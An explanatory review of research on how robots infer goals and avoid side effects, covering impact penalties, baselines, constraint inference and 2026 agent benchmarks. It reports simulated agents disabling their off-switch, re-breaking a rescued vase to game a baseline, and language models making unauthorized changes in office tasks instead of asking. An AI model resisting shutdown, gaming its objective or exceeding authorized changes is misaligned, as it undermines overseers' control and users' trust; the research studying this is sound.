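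### Goals as ranges of values

The goals discussed so far have mostly been exact places or yes/no conditions. In *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge*, Costinescu and Burschka (2025) argue that household goals are rarely so exact. Knives, for example, can go anywhere in their section of the drawer. They therefore describe a goal by the set of values that each relevant property may take, which can be a single value, a range, a combination of ranges or any value at all. A property that the goal does not mention may take any value.

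Their system learns such a goal from one demonstration, a store of general knowledge about objects and a series of questions to the user. In their example, someone pours milk from a carton into a bowl. The system compares the before and after states and asks which of the changed objects matter. The user chooses the bowl, because the carton was only a means of filling it. The system then asks which of the bowl's changed properties matter. The user chooses the amount of liquid and can ignore the bowl's position, which may have changed because someone bumped it.

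The stored knowledge defines an amount of liquid as a non-negative number and specifies which kinds of range the system can offer. The bowl contains 0.3 litres at the end, but the user accepts any amount from 0.28 to 0.32 litres and any container for liquids. After ten questions, the goal is for some container to hold between 0.28 and 0.32 litres.

Like motion reasoning, the questions address the problem of incidental changes, in this case by letting the user discard them. But they cover only properties that changed, a choice Costinescu and Burschka made because asking about the whole state would be tedious. If an unchanged vase had stood next to the bowl, the system would not have asked about it, and the goal would have allowed the vase to end up in any condition. Like the reward functions that Shah and colleagues infer, these goals do not refer to earlier values, so they cannot require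 a property to stay as it was.

In the researchers' experiments, a planner had to reach target amounts of liquid by pouring between a bowl, a milk carton and two cups. It found correct plans when the goal concerned one container, but some plans failed when the goal concerned several, because the planner worked on each condition separately and did not account for how pouring into one container changes the contents of another. The researchers suggest that a standard planning program would solve this problem.

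A standard planner would not protect the liquid in containers that the goal doesn't mention. In one test, the bowl held 0.2 litres, the carton and two cups held 0.1 litres each, and the goal was for one container to hold 0.42 to 0.45 or 0.48 to 0.52 litres. A simulated robot carried out a plan that emptied the carton and one cup into the bowl and added 0.02 litres from the other cup. This satisfied the goal, and would have satisfied it even if somebody had poured the two cups to drink.

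## Choosing a default for what no example changed

Every method of inferring a goal leaves some features that no example changed and no question covered. The inertia assumption helps a robot predict what will happen to these features, but the robot also needs a rule for how much it may change them. It can treat them all as free to change, keep them all as they are, change as few as possible, or avoid only the changes that remove future options. It might also get a separate default for each feature from a pretrained language model, which has learned from text what people usually care about.

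### The defaults in the kitchen

Before any penalty, the kitchen robot earns 6 points on the four-step route that breaks the vase and 4 on the six-step detour. Suppose that on another day the vase is out of the way, but the radio's cable lies across the short route and the robot would pull out the plug. The table shows which route the robot takes, with the points for the short route first:

| Default | Vase on the short route | Radio cable on the short route |
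|---|---|---|
| Leave everything free | short (6 against 4) | short (6 against 4) |
| Keep everything | long | long |
| Change as few features as possible | long | long |
| Subtract 1 point per changed feature | short (5 against 4) | short (5 against 4) |
| Subtract 3 points per changed feature | long (3 against 4) | long (3 against 4) |
| Subtract 5 points × share of options lost | long (3.5 against 4) | short (6 against 4) |

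Any penalty above the 2 points needed to save the vase also makes the robot take two extra steps to keep the radio on. The penalty sets how many extra steps the robot will take to protect any one feature. The owner might accept 50 extra steps to save the vase and none to keep the radio on, but a single penalty can't express both preferences. The total penalty also depends on how the designer divided the world into features. If the radio had separate features for its sound, display and power light, unplugging it would incur three times the penalty for breaking the vase.

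For the last row, suppose the robot can undo every change except breaking the vase. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 1,024 states of the kitchen. Breaking the vase leaves only 512, half as many, so the penalty is half of the 5 points. Unplugging the radio carries no penalty, because the robot can plug it in again.

The defaults differ more when every route does some damage. Suppose the vase stands on the short route and the cable lies across the long one. A robot that must keep everything has no acceptable plan, so it leaves the cup on the table. Each route changes one feature, so a robot that loses 3 points per changed feature takes the shorter route and breaks the vase. If the penalty is for lost options instead, the robot takes the long route and unplugs the radio, because that route scores 4 points and the short one scores 3.5.

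### Penalizing lost options

The last row of the table is a simple case of *relative reachability*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from a reward function for the task and subtract a penalty at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and d measures how far the robot's new state has departed from a *baseline* state s′, such as its starting state. They chose a penalty over a strict ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

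To define d, they first define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x. If the best route takes N steps, R is γᴺ, where γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90 and an unreachable state scores 0. With γ = 1, the distance doesn't matter. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states x in the set S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

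With γ = 1, breaking the vase scores 0.5 and unplugging the radio scores 0, as in the table. With γ below 1, unplugging the radio also gets a small penalty, because the robot would need extra steps to plug it back in.

A simpler penalty would consider only whether the robot can still return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues compared this penalty with relative reachability in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest solution pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer one pushes it sideways, and the robot can later push it back. But pushing it back leaves the robot on the other side of the box, so neither solution allows an exact return to the start. The simpler penalty was therefore at its maximum either way, so the robot took the shortest route and pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took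 the longer route, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

Relative reachability distinguishes large losses from small ones, but it can give similar losses very different weights. If the kitchen had ten vases, breaking the first would make half of all states unreachable, breaking the second would remove another quarter, and breaking the tenth would remove about a thousandth. The measure also places little or no penalty on harm the robot can reverse, such as emptying the cat's bowl, even if the cat goes hungry before the bowl is refilled. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help with both problems, but the default would again depend on information about what people want.

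Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options by rewards instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions, and penalizes actions that change how well it could do if it pursued them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total the robot can expect under auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the robot could earn totals of 10, 8 and 2 under three auxiliary rewards if it stands still, but 10, 4 and 3 if it knocks over the vase. The absolute changes add up to 5, and the totals for standing still add up to 20. With λ = 0.67, the default used by Turner and colleagues, the penalty for knocking over the vase is 0.67 × 5/20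 ≈ 0.17 points.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in their small grid worlds. Their explanation is that an action such as wedging a crate into a corner interferes with many objectives, so a random sample is likely to include some of them. They tested this only where a robot could learn the value of every state for every auxiliary reward, and they expect more complex environments to need rewards with some relation to the task.

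Relative reachability penalizes only lost options, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes gained ones. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage a robot that is about to be switched off from disabling its off-switch, which would give it more options. But the penalty also discourages improvements. If the robot finds a broken vase, mending it would create new options and therefore incur a penalty, much as "keep" would forbid the repair.

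### Which state should the robot compare with?

Amodei and colleagues warned that a robot penalized for any distance from the initial state would resist changes made by others. Relative reachability has the same defect if the starting state is the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The robot could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it took the dish off the belt. It took the dish because, if the person ate the sushi, every state containing it would become unreachable.

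As a remedy, Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing since the start. With this *inaction baseline*, the robot left the sushi alone, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline caused trouble with another conveyor belt, which carried a vase that would break at the end. The robot earned a reward for lifting the vase off, but inaction would have left it broken, so the intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. With discounted relative reachability (γ below 1), the robot lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

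The same could happen in the kitchen. Suppose the robot has learned the goal "the window is closed" from somebody who closes it when it rains. The demonstrator wanted a dry floor, but the learned goal does not include one. The floor would be wet if the robot had done nothing, so a dry floor incurs a penalty under the inaction baseline. This gives the robot a reason to spill some water after closing the window.

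Turner and colleagues proposed the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing for just the latest step. Each action then incurs its penalty once, and the robot gains nothing by undoing the result later. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation passed the sushi, vase and box tests of Krakovna and colleagues.

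Turner and colleagues also changed their own method one choice at a time in five grid worlds, with simulated robots that planned using a perfect model. The full version behaved as intended in all five. With the starting state as the baseline, the robot stopped a pallet that was already on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and when only losses counted, it disabled its off-switch. A version that learned without a model also disabled the off-switch. The version of relative reachability they tested failed in two of the five worlds, but it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. They expect it would pass all five with their choices, so the comparison doesn't show that measuring options by rewards works better than measuring them by states.

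The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would no longer save it. Researchers therefore compare two simulated futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing. This doesn't solve every case. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the inaction baseline, under which closing the door cancels the penalty.

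But the inaction baseline also made the robot put the vase back on the conveyor belt. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain that the robot should close the door again because opening it was only a means to the task, but should leave the vase off the belt because saving it was the task's purpose. Huang and colleagues' method for the sugar box and the storage area used the demonstrator's movements to make a similar distinction, but a penalty on lost options contains no information about purposes.

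Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the robot for as long as the task remains complete, which would give it a reason to leave the vase off the belt. Lindner and colleagues, who consider the problem unsolved, object that a reward high enough to do this may also outweigh the penalty for other damage, that some tasks have no final state, and that the robot would gain a reason to avoid being switched off.

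Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safe behaviour. If a robot driving a car on a winding road did nothing, it would crash. Under the stepwise baseline, it would therefore not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. And where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, everything the robot does takes the world far from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues argue that a heavy penalty then stops the robot from acting at all, while a light one fails to prevent serious damage. Better prediction makes this problem worse, because a robot that predicts consequences more accurately will find more of them to avoid.

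Someone also has to choose the penalty's weight, λ. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, the robot never reached its goal when λ was above 1. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designers' true preferences, which was hidden from the robot. They could do this only because they already knew what counted as damage. In 2020 they used the highest weight that still let the robot complete its task, which doesn't require that knowledge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight of attainable utility preservation while the system is running, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This presumably requires feedback on which outcomes are undesirable.

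All these methods are also hard to scale. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method rewards the robot for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only to the extent that it could have completed them after doing nothing. They tested it on puzzles in which the robot collects coins and can trap boxes against walls on the way. With two boxes, an ordinary learner caused two side effects per attempt, a neural-network approximation of the method caused 0.53, and the exact method caused none. With three boxes, the ordinary learner caused three and the approximation caused 1.04, but the exact method ran out of memory.

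### Protecting other agents' goals

A robot can preserve all its own options and still limit what others can do. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can reach it but shorter people can't. They therefore developed planning algorithms that can preserve other agents' ability to do what they may want to do, and compared them with one that changes as few features as possible.

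The algorithm for changing few features turns the problem into one that an existing planning program can solve. After reaching the goal, the planner has to tick off every feature that the goal doesn't mention, with a penalty of 1 for each feature that no longer has its original value. The robot's ordinary actions carry no penalty, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one with the fewest side effects, however long it takes. In the kitchen, a robot with this planner would walk any distance to avoid unplugging the radio.

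To protect other agents' goals, the planner also needs a list of those goals and of the agents who might pursue them. It searches for a plan that keeps as many of the goals achievable as possible. Goals can be weighted by importance or probability. A third algorithm protects particular plans instead of goals, so that the other agents don't have to replan.

Klassen and colleagues tried all three kinds of plan on the truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. The truck can clean up to three patches of ground, and the beaver and the raccoon have three possible goals between them. The ordinary plan changed 17 features and blocked all three goals. The plan with the fewest changes changed only 13 but still blocked all three, because it cleaned up oil without regard to where the animals might go. The goal-protecting plan blocked only one. In a floor-painting problem, minimizing changes cut the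 number of changed features from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable.

These results favour protecting goals over counting changes, if someone knows which goals to protect. Klassen and colleagues wrote the lists of goals by hand, and warn that a robot protecting the listed goals might disrupt other goals even more. Their algorithms also assume that the other agents act only after the robot has finished. *Be Considerate* (2021) extends this concern for other agents to reinforcement learning, where future-task methods had accounted only for the robot's own abilities.

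The extra planning takes time. For the truck, the planner needed half a second when it ignored side effects and 38 seconds when it protected goals. When Klassen and colleagues added two irrelevant copies of every object to a storage problem, the time to find the plan with the fewest changes rose from 7 to 164 seconds, not counting another 50 seconds to prepare the problem. A robot that records many features to notice side effects would face this delay in every task.

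### Defaults from pretrained models

In their position paper on learned planning models, Klassen and colleagues suggest building general knowledge bases of typical human preferences and social norms, which planners could use to fill out the goals people give them. A pretrained language model or vision-language model might serve this purpose. Unlike a count of changes or lost options, it could give the vase and the radio different defaults based on what people tend to think of each.

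Such a default would largely determine the answer. Suppose a model gives "keep" a probability of 99% for the vase and 5% for the radio, with "free" as the only alternative. Suppose also that each feature would change in only 1% of examples if nobody cared about it. Ten examples without a change raise these probabilities to 99.1% and 5.5%, which is too small a shift to correct a mistaken default.

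Several tests from 2026 examine related abilities. Most give the model an instruction instead of before-and-after examples, but the model still has to work out what to leave alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks with email, a calendar and a ticket system for tracking problems. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized. A program then replayed the model's actions and checked separately whether they achieved the goal and whether they included anything unauthorized.

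The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate depended heavily on what made the task risky:

| Source of risk | Example | Runs with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Two messages match "Alice's Q3 Plan email" | 38.8% |
| Tempting extra action | A customer's email has a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Similar-looking target | An older request resembles the latest one | 7.8% |
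| Change that affects others | A meeting to be moved includes outside partners | 6.5% |

The models often guessed at ambiguous requests even though they were instructed to ask. Ambiguous tasks inflate one of the study's main figures, that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. These tasks had no goal to check, so all their runs counted as successful. Among the unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

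How often a model achieved the goal poorly predicted how often it made unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of them and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Across all 11 models, the rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Each model attempted each task only once.

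The extra actions suggest a weakness of common knowledge as a source of defaults. A model that has learned how offices work may add a comment to the internal ticket because a helpful colleague might do so. Under the three readings, it treats the comment as a required value that the user forgot to mention. Some users would welcome the comment. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures whether a change was authorized, not whether it did harm, and describes its boundary between authorized and unauthorized changes as a default that other people could reasonably set differently.

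*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines the same problem in programs that maintain software systems. The instructions are harmless but don't specify whether the program should act, on what, or how far to go. The tasks are easy to complete but hard to complete safely, so the scoring rewards staying within the scope of the request instead of finishing the job.

*TaskGround* (2026) presents FullHome, a set of 400 household tasks in simulated homes. The model receives a complete description of the home and a request, and must produce a sequence of actions. It does not see the list of relevant objects, the exact goal or the constraints on how to do the task, all of which are used only for scoring. This is close to the kitchen robot's situation, but the score covers only the requirements that the designers thought of, so a model could break the vase and still get full marks if they forgot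 to include it.

A vision-language model could instead watch the robot and raise an alarm. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 438 test cases from physical simulations and generated video to measure how well such models detect a household robot's unsafe actions. They worry that slow perception and a lack of common sense can lead to dangerous errors in the home. Such an alarm might save the vase, but many frame conditions have nothing to do with safety. Even a model that detected every danger would not raise an alarm if the robot moved the plate to a different cupboard.

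## Inferring conditions from how the demonstrator acted

A robot needs defaults only where it lacks evidence, and a before-and-after example provides little. A learner has more evidence if it also sees the *path*, the states and actions between the two recorded states. The path shows that the demonstrator unlocked the cupboard and locked it again, which the recorded pair does not show. It can also show that she made some effort to leave something as it was.

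Suppose that walking past the vase on the short route has a 50% chance of knocking it over. If the vase is intact afterwards, the demonstrator may have taken a detour around it, or she may have taken the short route and been lucky. Taking the detour suggests that she cares about the vase and taking the short route suggests that she doesn't, but both can produce the same before-and-after example.

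### Rewards that explain a path

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, that people mostly choose well, a form that many later methods use. The reward of a path ζ is a weighted sum of its features:

R(ζ) = θᵀf(ζ)

Here f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals, such as the number of steps and the number of vases broken, and θ again holds the weights. As in Bobu and colleagues' method for corrections, a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward:

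P(ζ) = e^R(ζ) / Σ e^R(ζ′)

where the sum covers every path ζ′ she could have taken. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average feature totals in the demonstrations. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it is the most spread out and expresses no preference beyond those totals. The formula is exact only if every action has a certain outcome.

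The program learns each feature's weight by comparing the feature's average in the demonstrations with the average that the current weights predict. It raises the weight if the observed average is higher and lowers it if it is lower. Suppose the demonstrator put the cup away ten times, taking the six-step detour on nine trips and breaking the vase on the four-step route once. Each step subtracts 1 point. If the weight on a broken vase is zero, the formula predicts 8.8 broken vases in ten trips. Only one was broken, so the program lowers the weight until it reaches about −4.2 points, where the formula predicts one broken vase.

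Suppose that neither route goes near the radio's cable. The radio never turned off in the demonstrations, and the formula predicts that it never would, whatever its weight. The difference is always zero, so the weight stays where it started, usually at zero. The training method that Ziebart and colleagues used also tends to favour small weights. A weight near zero can therefore mean either that the demonstrator had chances to switch off the radio and didn't care whether she did, or that she never had a chance. The learned reward is the same in both cases, and a robot that later vacuums around the cable will act as if switching off the radio doesn't matter.

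Even a feature that did affect the demonstrator's choice may get the wrong weight. If she always takes the best path, any penalty above 2 points explains the detour, whether it is 3 points or 3,000. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe two known kinds of ambiguity. Doubling every weight does not change which path is best, so ambiguity about the weights' overall scale is harmless. Ambiguity about the penalty's relative size matters, but it shrinks if the learner watches an ideal demonstrator in enough different settings. For example, if she walks 5 extra steps to spare the vase but refuses to walk 50, the penalty is between 5 and 50 points.

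Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on about 13,000 trips by taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The program described each road by features such as type, speed and number of lanes, and learned weights for these features from a fifth of the usable trips. On the rest, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's on average, compared with 72% for a prediction based on travel time. This shows that the weights predict driving well on the same roads, but not that they match what the drivers wanted, since other weights might predict the same routes.

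### What one detour shows

Return to the vase that always breaks on the short route. Suppose that there are only two routes, that the learner knows what steps cost the demonstrator, and that all she wants apart from saving steps is to put the cup away. The probability that she takes the six-step route is then

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

If she must not break the vase, the short route is unavailable and the probability of the detour is 1. One detour therefore favours the constraint by 1 + e² to 1, or about 8.4 to 1, and two independent detours favour it by about 70 to 1. A learner that starts with a 20% probability for the constraint would raise it to 68% after one detour and 95% after two.

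In this version of the kitchen, a learner that knows the layout could reach the same figures from the before-and-after example alone, because an intact vase proves that the demonstrator took the detour. The path matters when the vase could also survive by luck. If the short route breaks the vase only half the time, a demonstrator who doesn't care will leave it intact with probability 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56. Seeing only the intact vase then favours the constraint by 1.8 to 1, while seeing the detour still favours it by 8.4 to 1. If the learner sees her walk straight past the vase, it can conclude that she accepted the risk.

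A demonstrator's detour around a vase does not show what she was avoiding. She may have been protecting the vase, a freshly mopped patch of floor beside it or a sleeping cat. If the vase starts out intact, the detour also doesn't show whether the vase must stay as it was ("keep") or must be intact ("required value").

### When the learner misjudges the costs

The figure of 8.4 depends on the assumption that each step costs the demonstrator 1 point. The table shows how the evidence changes with that cost:

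| Cost per step | Probability of the detour if the vase doesn't matter | Odds for the constraint after one detour | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 3.7 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 8.4 to 1 | 70 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 56 to 1 | 3,091 to 1 |

Missing a penalty altogether is worse. Suppose the short route crosses a slippery patch of floor, which the demonstrator dislikes as much as three extra steps. The short route then has a penalty of 7 points and the detour 6, so she will take the detour 73% of the time even if she cares nothing for the vase. One detour should therefore favour the constraint by only 1.4 to 1. After ten detours, a learner whose model omits the slippery floor will calculate odds of about 1.7 billion to 1 in favour of the constraint, when the correct figure is 23 to 1. Further demonstrations increase this error, because the demonstrator's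 dislike of the floor affects every trip in the same way.

The list of possible routes matters too. If there are three equally good six-step routes instead of one, seeing her take one of them favours the constraint by only 3.5 to 1, because even a demonstrator following the constraint would take that particular route just a third of the time. The result also depends on whether a model assigns probabilities to whole paths or to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. Their formula gives each path a probability of one third, but a model that chooses action by action gives the separate path 50% and the other two 25% each. If a constraint left only one path open, seeing that path taken would favour the constraint by 3 to 1 under their formula, and by 2 to 1 or 4 to 1 under the action-by-action model, depending on the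 path.

### Finding what cheaper paths have in common

A penalty of 4.2 points still lets the robot break the vase if the alternative is long enough. Researchers on *constraint inference* instead try to learn which states, actions or features the demonstrator treats as forbidden. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) start from the observation that if a demonstrator does a task in the most efficient permissible way, every more efficient path that obeys the known rules must break an unknown one.

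Their program divides the space into cells, samples paths more efficient than the demonstrated ones, and searches for a set of forbidden cells that every demonstration avoids and every more efficient path enters. Suppose the short route in the kitchen crosses three cells that the detour avoids. At least one of them must be forbidden, which leaves seven possible combinations. If the demonstrator later carries a plate to the sink through two of these cells, only the third, where the vase stands, can be forbidden.

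This works because the constraint applies to both tasks. Chou and colleagues look for constraints shared across tasks, such as the requirement that a car avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. They argue that a penalty would be harder to transfer, because it is unclear whether a movement avoided the penalty or improved the result of that particular task. Using different tasks helps considerably with frame conditions, since a demonstrator who puts away cups may never come near the radio, but over a month of different chores she will probably have to step around its cable.

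Chou and colleagues illustrated the gain on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. The table shows how many remained after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Using only the demonstrated paths | Also using the cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further task could have separated the last three sets, because no more efficient path went through just one of the two cells still in doubt. Another test used the steepness of the ground instead of positions. From one demonstrated path through hilly terrain, the program recovered the exact slope above which a robot would slip.

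The program needs to know the demonstrator's costs, and it can infer less if she is careless. If her path may cost up to a fraction δ more than the best permissible one, a cheaper path is certainly forbidden only if it costs less than her path's cost divided by 1 + δ. In the kitchen, the short route costs 4 and the detour 6, so if she might be 50% worse than optimal, we can't conclude from her detour that the short route is forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore used probabilities for people steering a simulated car. They treated paths more than 10% cheaper than the driver's as certainly forbidden, and gave paths closer in cost a lower probability of being forbidden. The error was the highest in any of their experiments.

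The number of cells also grows rapidly with the number of features. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) instead describes the permissible region with parameters, but still requires known costs and a simulator to generate the lower-cost paths.

### Choosing the most likely constraint

Several sets of forbidden cells may fit, and the argument from cheaper paths doesn't rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them with the formula of Ziebart and colleagues. If none of *N* demonstrations violates a constraint set C, their probability is

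P(D | C) = Π e^R(ξ) / Z(C)ᴺ

where the product covers the demonstrated paths ξ, and Z(C) adds up e^R for all the paths that C still allows. If any demonstration violates C, the probability is zero. The rewards are fixed, so the best constraint is the one that lowers Z(C) the most. It rules out the paths that an unconstrained person would have been most likely to take, without ruling out any that the demonstrator did take. In the kitchen, forbidding a broken vase removes the short route and lowers Z from 0.0208 to 0.0025, by the same factor of 8.4. Forbidding the radio to go silent removes neither route and leaves Z unchanged.

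Taken alone, this rule would forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, on a single state, action or feature, and stop when the next one improves the fit by less than a set threshold. With natural logarithms, a constraint that removes a share *m* of the expected behaviour improves their measure of fit by −ln(1 − *m*). At their usual threshold of 0.1, they add a constraint only if people would otherwise have violated it in at least 9.5% of cases. A true constraint against breaking a vase would never qualify if people would otherwise break it once in a hundred trips, however many demonstrations there were.

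More demonstrations help eliminate false constraints. If people violate a false constraint in 10% of trips, the chance that no demonstration violates it is 35% with ten demonstrations and about 0.003% with 100.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid where simulated agents could move in eight directions. From 100 demonstrations, it correctly found constraints on a feature, an action and several states. It missed the constraint against moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the agents would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed, and its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a constraint.

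In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. To learn how people value distance, the researchers first recorded people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The program then detected the obstacle from the change in their paths, though it missed some blocked cells and marked three free cells as blocked. Recordings without the obstacle can help keep the program from misjudging people's preferences. Someone who avoids the slippery kitchen floor will take the detour even when the vase isn't there, so a recording without the vase would help the program avoid attributing the detour to it.

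Like strict elimination, the method can learn a constraint only if no demonstration violates it, even by accident.

Later work keeps the principle but changes how programs represent the constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formulation. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that replace the list of constraints with an adjustable function that estimates whether behaviour is permissible. These methods alternate between improving the function and training a simulated agent to obey it, until the agent behaves like the demonstrator. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still sets out the formula from 2008. Newer algorithms that rely on that formula are also sensitive to misjudged costs.

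*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also explains that these methods usually assume known rewards because different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour. With the rewards fixed, the methods look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to implement this preference by penalising each added constraint. The penalty is itself a default, since it leaves everything unconstrained, including the radio, unless a constraint helps explain the demonstrator's behaviour.

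### Completing a partly stated goal

The person teaching a robot can often state part of the goal, such as putting the cup away, and leave the rest to be learned. Stuart Armstrong calls this problem *goal completion*, and his essay of that name illustrates it with a rocket that has to stop at a space station 36 units away. The penalty is 1 point for each turn, 10 points for an acceleration of 2 in either direction, which makes some passengers uncomfortable, and 1,000 points for an acceleration of 3, which kills some of them. The designers tell the program only about docking and the time penalty. It then observes human pilots, who use accelerations of 1 and arrive after 12 turns.

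If the program includes acceleration as a feature that might matter, it can learn the missing weights by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning while holding the stated weights fixed. It will learn to avoid accelerations of 2 and 3, but because the pilots never used either, their behaviour does not show that one is a hundred times worse than the other. Similarly, if a demonstrator protects both the vase and the radio whenever possible, a robot that later had to damage one of them would have no basis for choosing which.

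Armstrong suggests that the designers remedy this by stating a trade-off they know, for example from actuaries' estimates of the cost of injuries and deaths, or by supplying examples from emergencies. A pilot rushing medical supplies to the station might accept discomfort but not deaths, which would show that avoiding deaths matters more than avoiding discomfort.

Inference is harder if the program has no feature for acceleration. It calculates that the best plan uses accelerations of 2 and arrives after nine turns, and it cannot explain why the pilots take three turns longer by changing the weights on the features it has. Armstrong proposes that the program try out candidate features and add the one that best separates the pilots' actions from its own plan. The candidates must come from a short list or a prior, because a feature that simply listed the observed differences would explain them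 perfectly but be useless anywhere else. The program might first guess that only accelerating hard is bad, then add hard braking in the next round. It could also ask people whether a candidate makes sense before using it.

He also considers how a program should interpret an example of what not to do. People rarely warn against trivial faults or far-fetched disasters, so a warning probably concerns an action that someone might well take and that is more harmful than most such actions. "Don't break the vase" would then also indicate that the vase is somewhere it could easily get broken. He offers these ideas as a proposal, with the rocket as a worked example, and reports no experiments.

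### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Suppose the demonstrator spills water on the way to the cupboard, fetches a cloth and dries the floor before putting the cup away. The floor is dry before and after, but the actions in between suggest that if the floor gets wet, the robot should dry it before finishing. This rule is hard to express as a reward that depends only on the current state, because what the robot should do next depends on what has already happened.

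Some researchers therefore look for a formal specification of whole paths. One common form is an *automaton*, a small diagram of states and transitions that accepts or rejects a sequence of events. Its current state can record, for example, whether the plate started on the table, so an automaton can express "keep" as well as "required value".

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to avoid lava and reach a charging point on a grid. The agent slips into water, then detours to a drying area before heading for the charger. The learner knows about the lava and the charger in advance, and has to find the rule that the agent must dry off after entering water and before reaching the charger.

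There are infinitely many automata to choose from, so the method searches by repeating three steps:

1. It picks a candidate specification that fits the labelled paths collected so far. At the start there are none.
2. It uses a planner to calculate how surprising the demonstrations would be if the candidate were correct, and looks for a path that would make them less surprising if it had the opposite label.
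3. It adds that path to the collection with the new label. If this turns out to be a mistake, it can go back.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of a demonstration's probability. In the two-route kitchen example, the detour has a surprise of −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.1 if the goal is only to put the cup away. If the learner labels the short route a failure, only the detour remains, and its surprise falls to zero. This label gives the learner a negative example that the demonstrator could have provided only by breaking a vase. But the label is a guess, and its reliability depends on how accurately the planner models the demonstrator.

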